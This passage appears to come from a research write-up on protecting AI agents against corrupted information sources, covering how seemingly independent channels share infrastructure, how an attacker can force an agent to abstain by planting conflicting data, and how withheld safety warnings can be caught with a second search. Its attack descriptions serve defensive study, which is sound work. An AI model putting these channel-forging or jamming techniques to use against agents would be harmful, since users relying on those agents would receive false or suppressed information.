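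Channels can also look more independent than they are. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) describes an agent that can confirm which source code a package came from by checking the package registry, a signed build record and a reference in the code repository. But GitHub produces the build record and also hosts the repository, so someone who breaks into the repository can forge both the record and the reference. The same problem arises when an assistant consults several other models. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may provide much less independent information than their number suggests.

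Even if two channels are truly separate, a model can detect a disagreement between them but can't tell which value is true if an attacker could have corrupted either one. It can avoid acting on a false value by abstaining, but then anyone who controls one channel can force an abstention by planting a disagreement, much as a jamming document does.

A second channel works better against withholding, because the two channels need not contradict each other. One returns the liver warning while the other returns nothing about the liver. An empty search is weak evidence that no warning exists, so the model can reasonably act on the warning if it can confirm that it came from the regulator. This requires an extra search and perhaps a longer wait for the user, and a forged warning in the second channel could lead her to avoid a safe medicine.

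The experiment with the equipment manual comes closest to testing this idea, because an image of the page showed the limit that was missing from the extracted text. But the image and the text came from the same file, so the image would not have helped if the file's author had left the limit out.
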